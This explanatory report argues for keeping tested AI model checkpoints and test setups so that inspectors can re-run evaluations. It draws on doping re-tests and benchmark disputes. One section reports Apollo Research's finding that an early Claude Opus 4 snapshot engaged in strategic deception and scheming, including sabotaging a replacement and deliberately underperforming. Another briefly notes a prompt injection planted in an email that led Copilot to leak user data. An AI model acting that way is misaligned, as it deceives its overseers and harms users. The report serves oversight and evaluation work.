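Of the 65 Beijing cases, 60 came from re-tests in 2016, the last year in which the IOC could use the samples. If the IOC had discarded them after four years, in August 2012, before laboratories at the London Games had the long-term metabolite method, it would have caught only the five athletes from 2009. A retention period is too short if it ends before better tests arrive, and nobody can know in advance when that will be.

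The dates partly reflect the IOC's own choices. Each re-test uses up urine, so the IOC prefers to wait until close to the deadline unless it has good reason to act sooner. This caution can mean that few samples are re-tested. Before the 2012 deadline for the Athens samples, the IOC had re-tested only about 100 of them and found five positives. John Fahey, then president of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), asked, "Why bother taking samples for eight years if you're not going to reanalyze them?" DW's *Retests yes, but not really* also quotes his predecessor, Dick Pound, who called it a missed opportunity.

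Testing doesn't use up a model's weights, so an inspector could re-test an AI model whenever a better method appeared. The athletics federation's results suggest that repeated testing can be worthwhile even with urine samples, which are limited. In 2012, its first re-analysis of samples from the 2005 world championships found six positives, and a second led to proceedings against 28 more athletes, Athletics Africa reported.

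Re-tests find less when the original test was already good. By March 2026, the International Testing Agency (ITA) had reported eleven positives from re-tests of samples from the 2016 Rio Games, compared with 73 violations from London. The ITA (2023) noted that the Rio laboratory already had the steroid method that detected most of the London cases. That probably explains part of the difference, though the number of samples re-tested and the amount of doping also matter. Even at Rio, the ITA (2026) attributed most of the new findings to better methods.

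How long to keep an AI model would similarly depend on how fast tests improve after its release. Consistent practices for AI testing are still new, so tests are likely to improve a lot. Keeping a model for two years would allow perhaps two useful re-tests if testers develop a much better method every year, but none if they need five years to develop one.

The FDA's batch rule instead depends on how long patients may still be taking the drug. Its treatment of active ingredients would suit AI well, because one ingredient can go into many batches, just as a developer can build several products from one checkpoint. Under an equivalent rule, the developer would count the checkpoint's retention period from the withdrawal of the last product based on it.

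### Is it fair to re-test years later?

Anti-doping bodies say a late re-test applies a new method to a ban that was in force when the athlete gave the sample. This is their answer to the objection that re-testing judges people by a standard that did not exist at the time. They re-tested the London samples only for substances prohibited in 2012, and the steroids in the Rio cases were on the banned list in 2016. International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov* describes one of the Rio cases. Daurov gave a sample on August 12, 2016, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled against him on September 18, 2026, under the anti-doping rules of the Rio Games.

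Athletes may have to answer an accusation ten years after giving a sample, when memories have faded and some people have died. The London cases include Besik Kudukhov, a wrestler who died before the IOC published its decision. The time limit partly helps by giving athletes a date after which nobody can bring a new case. They can also offer an explanation, ask for an analysis of the B-sample, a second portion of the same urine, and appeal. The IOC doesn't reallocate a medal until these procedures are over, which protects the accused athlete but makes the rightful winner wait even longer.

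More sensitive tests can also catch innocent people. In some Beijing samples, the laboratory found very low levels of clenbuterol, a banned drug that farmers in some countries give to livestock. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* (2018) reproduces the IOC's explanation that all the levels were low enough to have come from contaminated meat. The IOC consulted WADA about whether to proceed, described the athletes as innocent and withheld their names. AI testers would need a similar threshold. With enough attempts, they may get a dangerous answer from almost any model, and they would learn little about the risk to the public from a single answer.

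The reply about old bans and new methods is weaker for AI, because an athlete who took a steroid usually knew it, whereas a developer may not have known what its model could do. Suppose testers in 2028 use a new technique on Heron, the invented model described earlier, and Heron gives dangerous answers to 120 of the 200 requests. That would show that Heron was less safe than customers thought, but not that the developer's published score of 95% was false, since the original test might still produce 95%. The testers should therefore run the original test as well as the new one, which they can do only if somebody has kept the original tasks and grader along with the weights.

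## AI models that were tested in one version and released in another

Testers can repeat an original test only if they have the model that was tested, and that model may never have been released. In 2024 and 2025, a leaderboard, a puzzle benchmark and a safety test each produced widely quoted results for a version that customers could not use.

In the generic drug cases, a manufacturer disguised one product as another. The AI cases are less clear-cut, because a developer might deceive people about which version it tested, test a different version and say so, or keep improving a model after the testers have finished. A stored copy can show that two versions differ, and by how much, but not whether the developer meant to deceive anyone.

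### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In a list of highlights in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. In the same list, Meta invited readers to download Maverick without mentioning that they would get a different model.

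Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many people had already commented that the model on LMArena behaved very differently from Maverick elsewhere, even when they used the system prompt Meta recommended. The article criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

The leaderboard entry was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests behind the rating and added the downloadable version to the site. AINews reported that the downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

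Meta replied that it often tried out different variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry as experimental. But Meta had not explained that the result did not apply to the model people could download. A report from The Verge, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes the practical harm to software developers, who use such rankings to choose a model but could not get the abilities this ranking reflected.

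The public evidence doesn't establish that Meta meant to deceive anyone. Its announcement disclosed enough for a careful reader, but not an ordinary one, to work out that there were two models. No drug company disclosed even that much about its disguised capsules. One more sentence in the announcement, saying that the 1417 score belonged to a model Meta was not releasing, would have prevented most of the confusion.

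Because Maverick's weights are public, anyone with a stored copy of the experimental weights could have compared the two and confirmed within minutes that they differed. Testers could also have checked whether training a model to please voters had changed how it handled dangerous requests. The 2,000 published contests only partly answer that question, because they show how the model replied to visitors' questions, not how it would have answered a safety test.

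### How many variants, and which one gets published

Researchers from Cohere, Stanford and other institutions soon made a broader complaint about LMArena. They alleged that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release and published only the best score, according to Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*. In a passage Willison quotes, the researchers say they learned about private testing of multiple variants when they asked why their own model was appearing less often than others.

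LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could submit as many private variants as the site had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it published results only for publicly available models. It added that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models that year.

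Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, even if every company has the same opportunity to do it. If 27 variants are equally good and chance shifts their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Retesting a stored copy of the winning variant would probably give a lower score, but to identify the cause, an inspector would also need a record of how many variants the company had entered.

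### What LMArena requires now

LMArena's older rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, let companies test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. They already required third-party products built on other companies' models to stay unchanged while they were on the leaderboard. By September 8, 2025, LMArena had added a rule that it would mark the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough people had voted on the public version.

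The site is now called Arena. By April 30, 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed a company to publish a model's score at launch, up to two weeks before the model became publicly available. To do so, the company must confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one it intends to release, and must keep the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days. If the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the model.

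That version of the policy still let a company choose the system prompt for the test, so the same weights could have performed differently for ordinary customers. The most recent text, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes the sentence allowing this.

Neither version explains how Arena would discover a difference. New votes provide a rough check, since a large fall in the rating after release would look suspicious. But Arena's minimum is 1,000 votes, and with 1,000 for each model, two identical models could differ by about 30 points by chance, so a company could make a moderate change without anyone noticing. Hashes of both sets of weights would reveal any change, if Arena could confirm which files had produced the answers. The 30 days of access are enough to collect votes but not to investigate a complaint that arrives the following year.

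### OpenAI's o3 in December and in April

ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation whose ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. On December 20, 2024, it reported how a new OpenAI model called o3 had done on the first set of these puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had scored 5%.

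OpenAI released a model named o3 the following April. ARC Prize tested it on the same set of puzzles, reported the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and began to call the December model "o3-preview".

| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 76% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High compute | 88% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
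| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | No reliable score |

The released model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. At high effort it answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, or about 30, so its full score could have been between 30% and 93%. ARC Prize, which left this result off its leaderboard, thought the true score was well below 82% because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first.

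OpenAI confirmed that the two models were different. ARC Prize listed the changes:

- OpenAI had fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products.
- The released model could work with images, while the preview handled only text.
- Customers could not get the amount of computing power that the preview had used.
- The preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. OpenAI did not train the released model directly on it, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles were public.

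This difference was disclosed. Nobody could buy o3 in December, so no customer received something other than what OpenAI had tested, and Chollet's statement already mentioned the extra computing power and the training on public puzzles. The shared name caused the confusion, because a customer who remembered the 88% score and bought "o3" in April got a model that scored at most 53% in ARC Prize's official results. OpenAI and ARC Prize explained the difference within about a week of the release, without giving anybody a copy of the old model.

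It is unclear from their explanation how much each change contributed. Anyone with a stored copy of o3-preview could measure this by running it with the computing power available to customers. If it scored 60%, about 28 points of the fall from 88% would be due to computing power, and the remaining seven to changes in the model. The split would matter to customers because computing power gets cheaper, so a model that performs badly only for lack of it may soon perform well. It would matter to safety testers for the same reason if the test measured a dangerous ability.

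The preview also drew attention for its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI's o3*, which summarises an article from December 2024, describes a rise from 2% to 25%. Comparing the preview's 25% with a score for the released model requires knowing how much computing power each run used.

### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their users or developers, to look for faults its own staff might have missed. Apollo received an early snapshot, or checkpoint, of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on the model's safety tests, reproduces Apollo's conclusions. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was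 capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either to the public or inside the company.

Anthropic released a later version. It said that Apollo's findings largely matched its own, and it attributed them mostly to the early snapshot being much too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only set of fine-tuning data that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and, because it did not think the omission was the only cause, made several other changes to the training. In one of its tests, system prompts asked the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

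Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on its own similar tests, it believed that the final model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models".

Some readers thought that Anthropic should have asked Apollo back. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to, but was much more critical of companies that admit no risks at all. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* gives a better reason for a second test. A glaring fault can hide subtler ones, because testers attribute everything they see to the fault they know about. Once the developer has fixed that fault, another outside test is almost as useful as the first.

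The second test came on June 19, four weeks after the release. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compared the released model with the early snapshot on seven tasks. "Scheming" here includes sabotaging a replacement model or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one setting, the instructions gave the model a goal and added that nothing else mattered. In the other, they left out that statement, and for one task they gave no goal at all.

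Without the pressure, the released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the pressure, the overall rate of scheming did not change significantly; the model did better on four tasks and worse on three.

These results support only part of Anthropic's prediction. If excessive obedience to system prompts was the main cause, one might expect the largest improvement in the tests with the most forceful system prompts, and Apollo Research found no improvement there. However, the goals in Apollo's prompts were mostly harmless, such as promoting renewable energy, so training the model to resist harmful instructions may not have affected how it responded to them.

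Apollo Research remained unsure whether its recommendation had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or what safeguards the finished product would have, and it found the results of such artificial scenarios hard to apply to real use. It said it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment, which is close to what Anthropic did.

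This was ordinary development, and Anthropic disclosed it in unusual detail. It admitted that nobody had run Apollo's tests on the final model, so readers knew exactly what was missing. But somebody still had to run the tests to find out how the final model would perform, and Apollo could do so in June because the model was on sale.

A stored copy would matter more for the early snapshot, which was not on sale. Apollo was building a better set of tests but did not have them ready in time for the snapshot. If Anthropic has kept the snapshot, Apollo could still run those tests on it and find out whether its original warning was justified, much as laboratories used new methods on old heparin. Testers could also train a copy of the snapshot on the missing data to see how much of the problem that alone would have fixed.

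### How precisely developers identify the version they tested

An inspector can ask for a stored checkpoint only if the published result identifies it. Anthropic states that the results in its report come from the final, deployed model unless it specifies otherwise. It describes the exceptions with phrases such as "an early snapshot" and "an intermediate snapshot". Readers can see from these that a result may not apply to the product, which is what they most need to know, but a company with a dozen early snapshots could later give an inspector any of them.

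Anthropic's snapshots had different strengths, some in biology and others in cyberattacks or independent work. The report it gave to the people deciding on the release combined the highest scores that any snapshot achieved in each area. If one snapshot scored 70% in biology and 40% in cyberattacks, and another scored 60% and 55%, the report would show 70% and 55%, a combination that neither achieved. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but an inspector checking the report would need both snapshots and precise labels showing which one produced each score.

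Outside testers' labels are not much better at identifying the exact version tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, refers to "an early Opus 4 snapshot" and "gpt-5-thinking". The second is a product name that OpenAI used for several versions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, records that outside testers received early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final candidates for release.

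Some answers in the same comparison are more specific. Google's outside testers used "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Preview 05-06)", a dated version, with its safety filters switched off. xAI, the developer of Grok 4, told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version that went through its final round of safety tests. An inspector would want this assurance most, but it comes from the company's answer to a survey, and readers can't check it. A dated label can also mislead if the developer changes the model behind it. Meta's label, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was the most specific in any of these cases, and people still confused the two models.

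A developer that keeps a model may not have the records of its tests. Google, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they did not keep the testers' questions or the model's answers. This protects the testers' methods from the developer, but it also means that a developer could store the tested checkpoint for years and still be unable to repeat the test unless the testers had kept their own records.

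### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test each model both without its safeguards and with them, and publish both sets of results. Testing without safeguards estimates how much harm someone could do if they stole the weights or found a way around the protections, while testing with safeguards measures how well the protections work.

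Either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still have dangerous knowledge that a clever attacker can reach. It might be suitable for sale over the internet, where the company controls access, but unsuitable for public download. If a model helps with dangerous requests but knows nothing useful, it may do little harm now, but it may also show that the company's safeguards would fail in a more capable successor.

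In early 2025, few companies published dangerous-capability results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Google reported results only with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but did not say how often it still refused requests. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. The proposal would have companies use standard definitions and give both sets of results to approved government bodies.

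Under the proposal, an inspector must also identify a second version of the model, which is not always an earlier checkpoint. If a developer trains a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, no version without safeguards exists. Bowen and colleagues say that the developer must then build a "helpful-only" model for the test. Customers never use this model, but if the developer deletes it after testing, nobody can check half of the published results.

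In other cases, the weights stay the same and only the safeguards around them change. Anthropic sent Claude Opus 4 tens of thousands of requests, most of them plainly harmful, and the model responded harmlessly to 98.43%. Anthropic then repeated the biology questions with the stricter safeguards it had introduced for this model. These blocked every remaining harmful answer to those questions, raising the overall figure to 98.76%. Anthropic could recheck both results with one stored checkpoint, but only if it also kept the safeguards.

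A helpful-only model is the version a thief would most want, because it will answer the dangerous questions that the released model refuses. Bowen and colleagues warn that theft is a particularly acute danger for organisations that keep such weights for research. A rule on reserve samples could allow developers to store helpful-only models under tighter security than other versions, or to keep only the training data and instructions needed to rebuild one. However, a rebuilt model would not be identical to the original, so it could be used for a re-test but not for an identity check.

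### The case for testing early and changing the model later

Developers have good reason to test earlier versions of a model as well as the one they will sell. Anthropic tested snapshots throughout training to see how dangerous abilities developed, and its specialists reported problems to the staff who were still training the model. If Apollo had seen only the final version of Opus 4, it could not have warned Anthropic about the early one. A developer that first learns of a fault days before the release must either delay it or rush the repair.

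Developers can also have good reasons to change a model after testing it. Anthropic had to change Opus 4 because the tests had gone badly, and the computing behind o3-preview's best score was so expensive that OpenAI could hardly have offered it to ordinary customers. A rule against changing a model after testing would penalise companies for fixing problems and encourage them to put off testing until the end of development.

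A developer with a duty to keep the tested version could still change its model, as long as it kept a copy of each version that produced a result it published or used in deciding on a release. For Opus 4, that would include the early snapshot Apollo tested, the snapshots used for the combined capability scores, and the final model, but not the many others that Anthropic saved during development.

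Such a duty could still discourage early testing if companies feared that every bad result from an unfinished model would be held against them. Apollo Research reported that people sometimes misunderstood its warning after Anthropic published it. Anthropic chose to take that risk, and a company that did not disclose its early tests would have avoided the criticism. An inspector could reduce this problem by counting a fault in an early snapshot as evidence about the final model only if the developer could not show that it had tested for the fault again.

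## Running a stored model again: what can be reproduced

A model often answers the same question differently when an inspector runs it again, even with the right snapshot and settings that should remove all randomness. The inspector may expect the same answers as before because the weights haven't changed, and a computer that does the same arithmetic on the same numbers should get the same result.

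### The same question, asked 1,000 times

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Researchers gave a large, openly available Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date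 of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so the discrepancies in a language model are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny discrepancy can change which one ranks higher. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers then diverge.

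Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor and got an identical result every time. The lab concluded that the changing order does not come from a processor's many cores finishing their work in an unpredictable sequence, which is a common explanation.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial totals, which changes the order. Users can't see or control how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to them.

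Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which this happens so that the order of additions stays the same for any batch size. With the new software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but it was slower. In a test with a smaller model on one processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 after the researchers improved one of the operations.

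A developer could probably accept a test that takes 60% longer, since it wouldn't have to slow down the service for its customers. But the test would then run on different serving software from the customers' service, and the developer would have to check that the difference didn't affect safety.

Others have since worked on reducing the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, an open-source serving program. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how often the batch size changes a token in two small Llama models and found rates of about 0.3% to 0.6%. Because these changes are rare, it proposes doing the slower calculation only where a change is likely. Even 0.4% is a lot for an inspector, because one changed token in every 250 on average is enough to alter most long answers.

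### What exact replay requires

To get exactly the same answer, an inspector needs the same weights in the same numerical format, the same input down to the last character, and the same sampling settings. The serving software must add numbers in a fixed order. Its version and the type of processor should also match, because changing either may give a different value, according to Thinking Machines Lab. If the temperature was above zero, the inspector also needs the random seed, the number from which the software generates its apparently random choices.

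The developer has to arrange much of this before the original test. If it used ordinary serving software and did not record the batch sizes, nobody can reconstruct them two years later. An inspector who switched to the fixed-order software would get answers that matched one another but not necessarily the published ones. Hardware is the harder problem over long periods, because anyone can copy an old program, but a working processor of the right type may be easy to find after two years and difficult to find after ten.

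Inspectors can avoid some of these difficulties by checking an old answer without generating it again. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method in which the checker feeds the recorded question and answer into the model together. In one pass, the model calculates the probabilities for every position in the answer, given the recorded text before it. The checker then uses the recorded seed to work out which token the software would have picked at each position, and counts the mismatches. Because each position is checked against the recorded text, a rounding difference that changes one token produces one mismatch and doesn't alter the rest of the answer.

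*DiFR* (2025) uses a similar comparison with a shared seed to check whether a hosting company is running the model it claims to run. Researchers often report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When a host had compressed the weights to four bits per number, *DiFR* detected it with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output.

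Rerunning a stored model could also help connect it to the original test, which a later hash comparison can't do. If the testers kept their own transcripts, an inspector could feed them into the checkpoint that the developer hands over and check whether it would have written them, because a transcript's wording is some evidence of which model wrote it. Nothing inside the laboratory's capsule connected it to the study in this way, so Bolar could dispute where it came from.

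However, the transcript must be complete. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer's tokens depend on that reasoning, but developers often show outsiders only a summary of it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify models from such summaries because outside auditors typically see only the customer interface and can't control sampling or read internal logs. Outside testers who want to use their transcripts as evidence later should ask the developer, when they agree to do the test, either to give them the seed and the full reasoning or to deposit both with a third party.

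### Repeating a test when the answers vary

When exact replay is impossible, an inspector can repeat the test and compare the model's success rate with the original result. This works fairly well for short questions, because a test can include hundreds of them. It works less well for tasks in which a model uses tools for hours, because each attempt is expensive and testers may make only a few.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a task of this kind, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according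 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Chance could easily explain why one checkpoint had twice as many successes as the other. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, assumes that the two checkpoints are equally good, so that the nine successes fall at random among the 20 attempts. In 62,120 of the 167,960 possible arrangements, one checkpoint gets at least six successes and the other gets three or fewer. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, which means that a gap at least this large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons even if the checkpoints were identical.

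Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. The older checkpoint had three successes, so the newer one would have needed nine to meet that threshold.

Suppose the true success rates are 30% and 60%, and the inspector wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of attempts per checkpoint is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

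Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average, 0.45. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 42 attempts per checkpoint, or 49 with a correction that brings the approximation closer to Fisher's test. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 49 attempts on each of the two checkpoints could use 9.8 billion tokens in total. To distinguish success rates of 30% and 40%, the inspector would need about 356 attempts per checkpoint, even without the correction.

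AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had failed to complete it. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test that combines both networks gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold. AISI also counts the steps completed in each attempt, and the older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. An inspector could learn more from each attempt with these counts, because they distinguish a model that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 3.

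A re-test that reproduces the published score is weak evidence that the inspector has the right model, because different models can get the same score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the older Mythos Preview checkpoint, which is from a different company. Even to confirm the score, the inspector should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then make enough attempts to rule it out.

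### Comparing a service with a stored copy

FDA chemists can identify a reserve tablet by comparing it with the brand-name drug. An inspector who can get both model files can compare their hashes, but one who can reach a model only over the internet has to compare its answers with those of a reference copy, which is the closest equivalent to the FDA's chemical comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might replace the advertised model with a smaller one from the same family, a version with extra training, or another company's model.

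The comparison requires a trustworthy reference. Anyone with enough computing power can produce one by running a model whose weights are public, such as Llama. When the weights are secret, only the developer can provide a reference, unless an independent party holds a stored copy.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early method for checking whether a service runs the same model as a reference, using only text from both. The auditor sends the same prompts to each, collects several answers to every prompt, and compares them position by position. If the models are the same, two answers from different sources should match about as often as two from the same source. If they match less often, by more than chance would explain, the service is running something different.

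In their main simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With ten continuations per passage, the test detected compressed weights and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected the mildest compression much less often. It also detected additional training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test passages were ordinary prose.

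Swapping one model for another was easier to detect, and the test caught nearly every such swap. However, it could miss a swap within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had matched Meta's weights, the test's 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two. Some services' answers were further from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so the method would suit random checks on many services.

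But a difference in the answers doesn't prove that the provider changed the weights. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied services that write and run code for their customers. Providers may legitimately change the system prompt, the sampling settings or the amount of reasoning. The researchers ran one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine permitted configurations and checked it with six existing methods. Every method wrongly flagged the honest provider in at least one configuration. Three of them, including the one from Gao and colleagues, did so in every audit in which the provider had only switched off the model's reasoning.

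When Lu and colleagues compared services with the default configuration alone, their own behavioural measurements produced false accusations in 23.7% of audits on average, and in 37.0% after they collected four times as much evidence. The tests correctly detected a difference, but the provider was allowed to make it.

Lu and colleagues show why an auditor can't solve the problem by ignoring small differences. Three of the permitted changes affected the model's behaviour more than three alterations to its weights did. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest provider missed all three alterations, including the one a safety inspector would probably most want to catch, which had removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

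In their alternative, the auditor runs the reference model in every permitted configuration, collects several kinds of evidence from the service, and accepts the provider's claim only if a single configuration explains all of that evidence. Otherwise a substitute could pass by resembling one configuration in its use of tools and another in its wording. In tests involving 44 models, the method had an average AUC above 0.99, while existing methods averaged below 0.77. These results come from the method's own developers, some of whom work for StepFun, an AI company. The finding about false accusations is better supported, since it appeared in all six earlier methods as well as in their own measurements.

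A developer keeping a reserve sample should therefore store a list of permitted configurations with the weights, and make that list before any dispute begins. If the developer could add to the list later, it might explain away any mismatch as the result of a permitted setting, much as Bolar blamed switched lot numbers.

### What an agent test needs besides the model

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. To test one again, an inspector needs the scaffold and everything it connects to. Suppose Heron's developer tests whether the agent can be tricked into sending a customer's bank details to a stranger. Heron reads a simulated inbox, searches a real travel website, books a ticket with a payment tool and writes a report, which another company's language model grades. Three years later, the weights may still work, but the scaffold, inbox, website, payment tool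 and grading model may not.

The scaffold's code includes limits that can change the result. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cybersecurity tasks so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. An inspector who had the right code but set a higher token limit than the original could wrongly conclude that the model was more dangerous than the one first tested.

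Repeating a test requires the exact version number of each tool, and preferably a copy of the program. An update may have fixed a software flaw that the model was originally asked to exploit, which would make the model seem safer than before. The environment, meaning the computers, files and accounts that the agent works with, also needs to match the original. The tester can preserve it by saving an image of each machine, and can set the machine's clock to the original date because passwords and security certificates may expire.

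The environment also includes whatever the agent reads. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal a user's sensitive information by placing malicious instructions in an email. Repeating that test properly would require the email.

Outside services are harder to freeze, because the tester doesn't control them. The travel website in Heron's test may have since closed or changed its layout. The developer could record every page Heron visits in the original test and play the recordings back later, but if Heron searches for a different date during the re-test, there will be no recorded page to show it. A simulated website that can answer any reasonable request avoids this problem, though it is less realistic and the developer has to build it before the original test.

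The grader may also become unavailable if it was another company's model, because the developer can't store its weights and the other company may withdraw it. Gringras's results suggest that replacing the grader could make the new score meaningless. To avoid this problem, the developer can use a grader with public weights, which anyone can keep. Otherwise, it can save a set of answers marked by people, so that an inspector can check how closely a new grader's marks match theirs.

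The following list covers what an inspector would need for a full re-run:

| What to keep | Why an inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| The weights of each checkpoint behind a published result, in the numerical format used for the test | Later or compressed weights may give different answers |
| System prompts, sampling settings, reasoning settings and random seeds | They change the answers and make exact checks possible |
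| Safeguards, with a record of which ones were on | A refusal may have come from a filter and not from the model |
| Serving software, its version and the type of processor | Both can affect the arithmetic |
| The list of configurations the developer permits | It separates a legitimate change from a substitution |
| Scaffold code, including limits on tokens, time and attempts | A different budget can change the result |
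| Tools and their exact versions | Updates can make a task easier, harder or impossible |
| Images of the test machines, with their files, accounts and clock settings | The agent's actions depend on what it finds there |
| Recordings or simulations of outside services | The real ones may change or close |
| Tasks, instructions and expected answers | Small changes in wording can change a score |
| The grader, its instructions and some answers marked by people | A new grader may mark the same answers differently |
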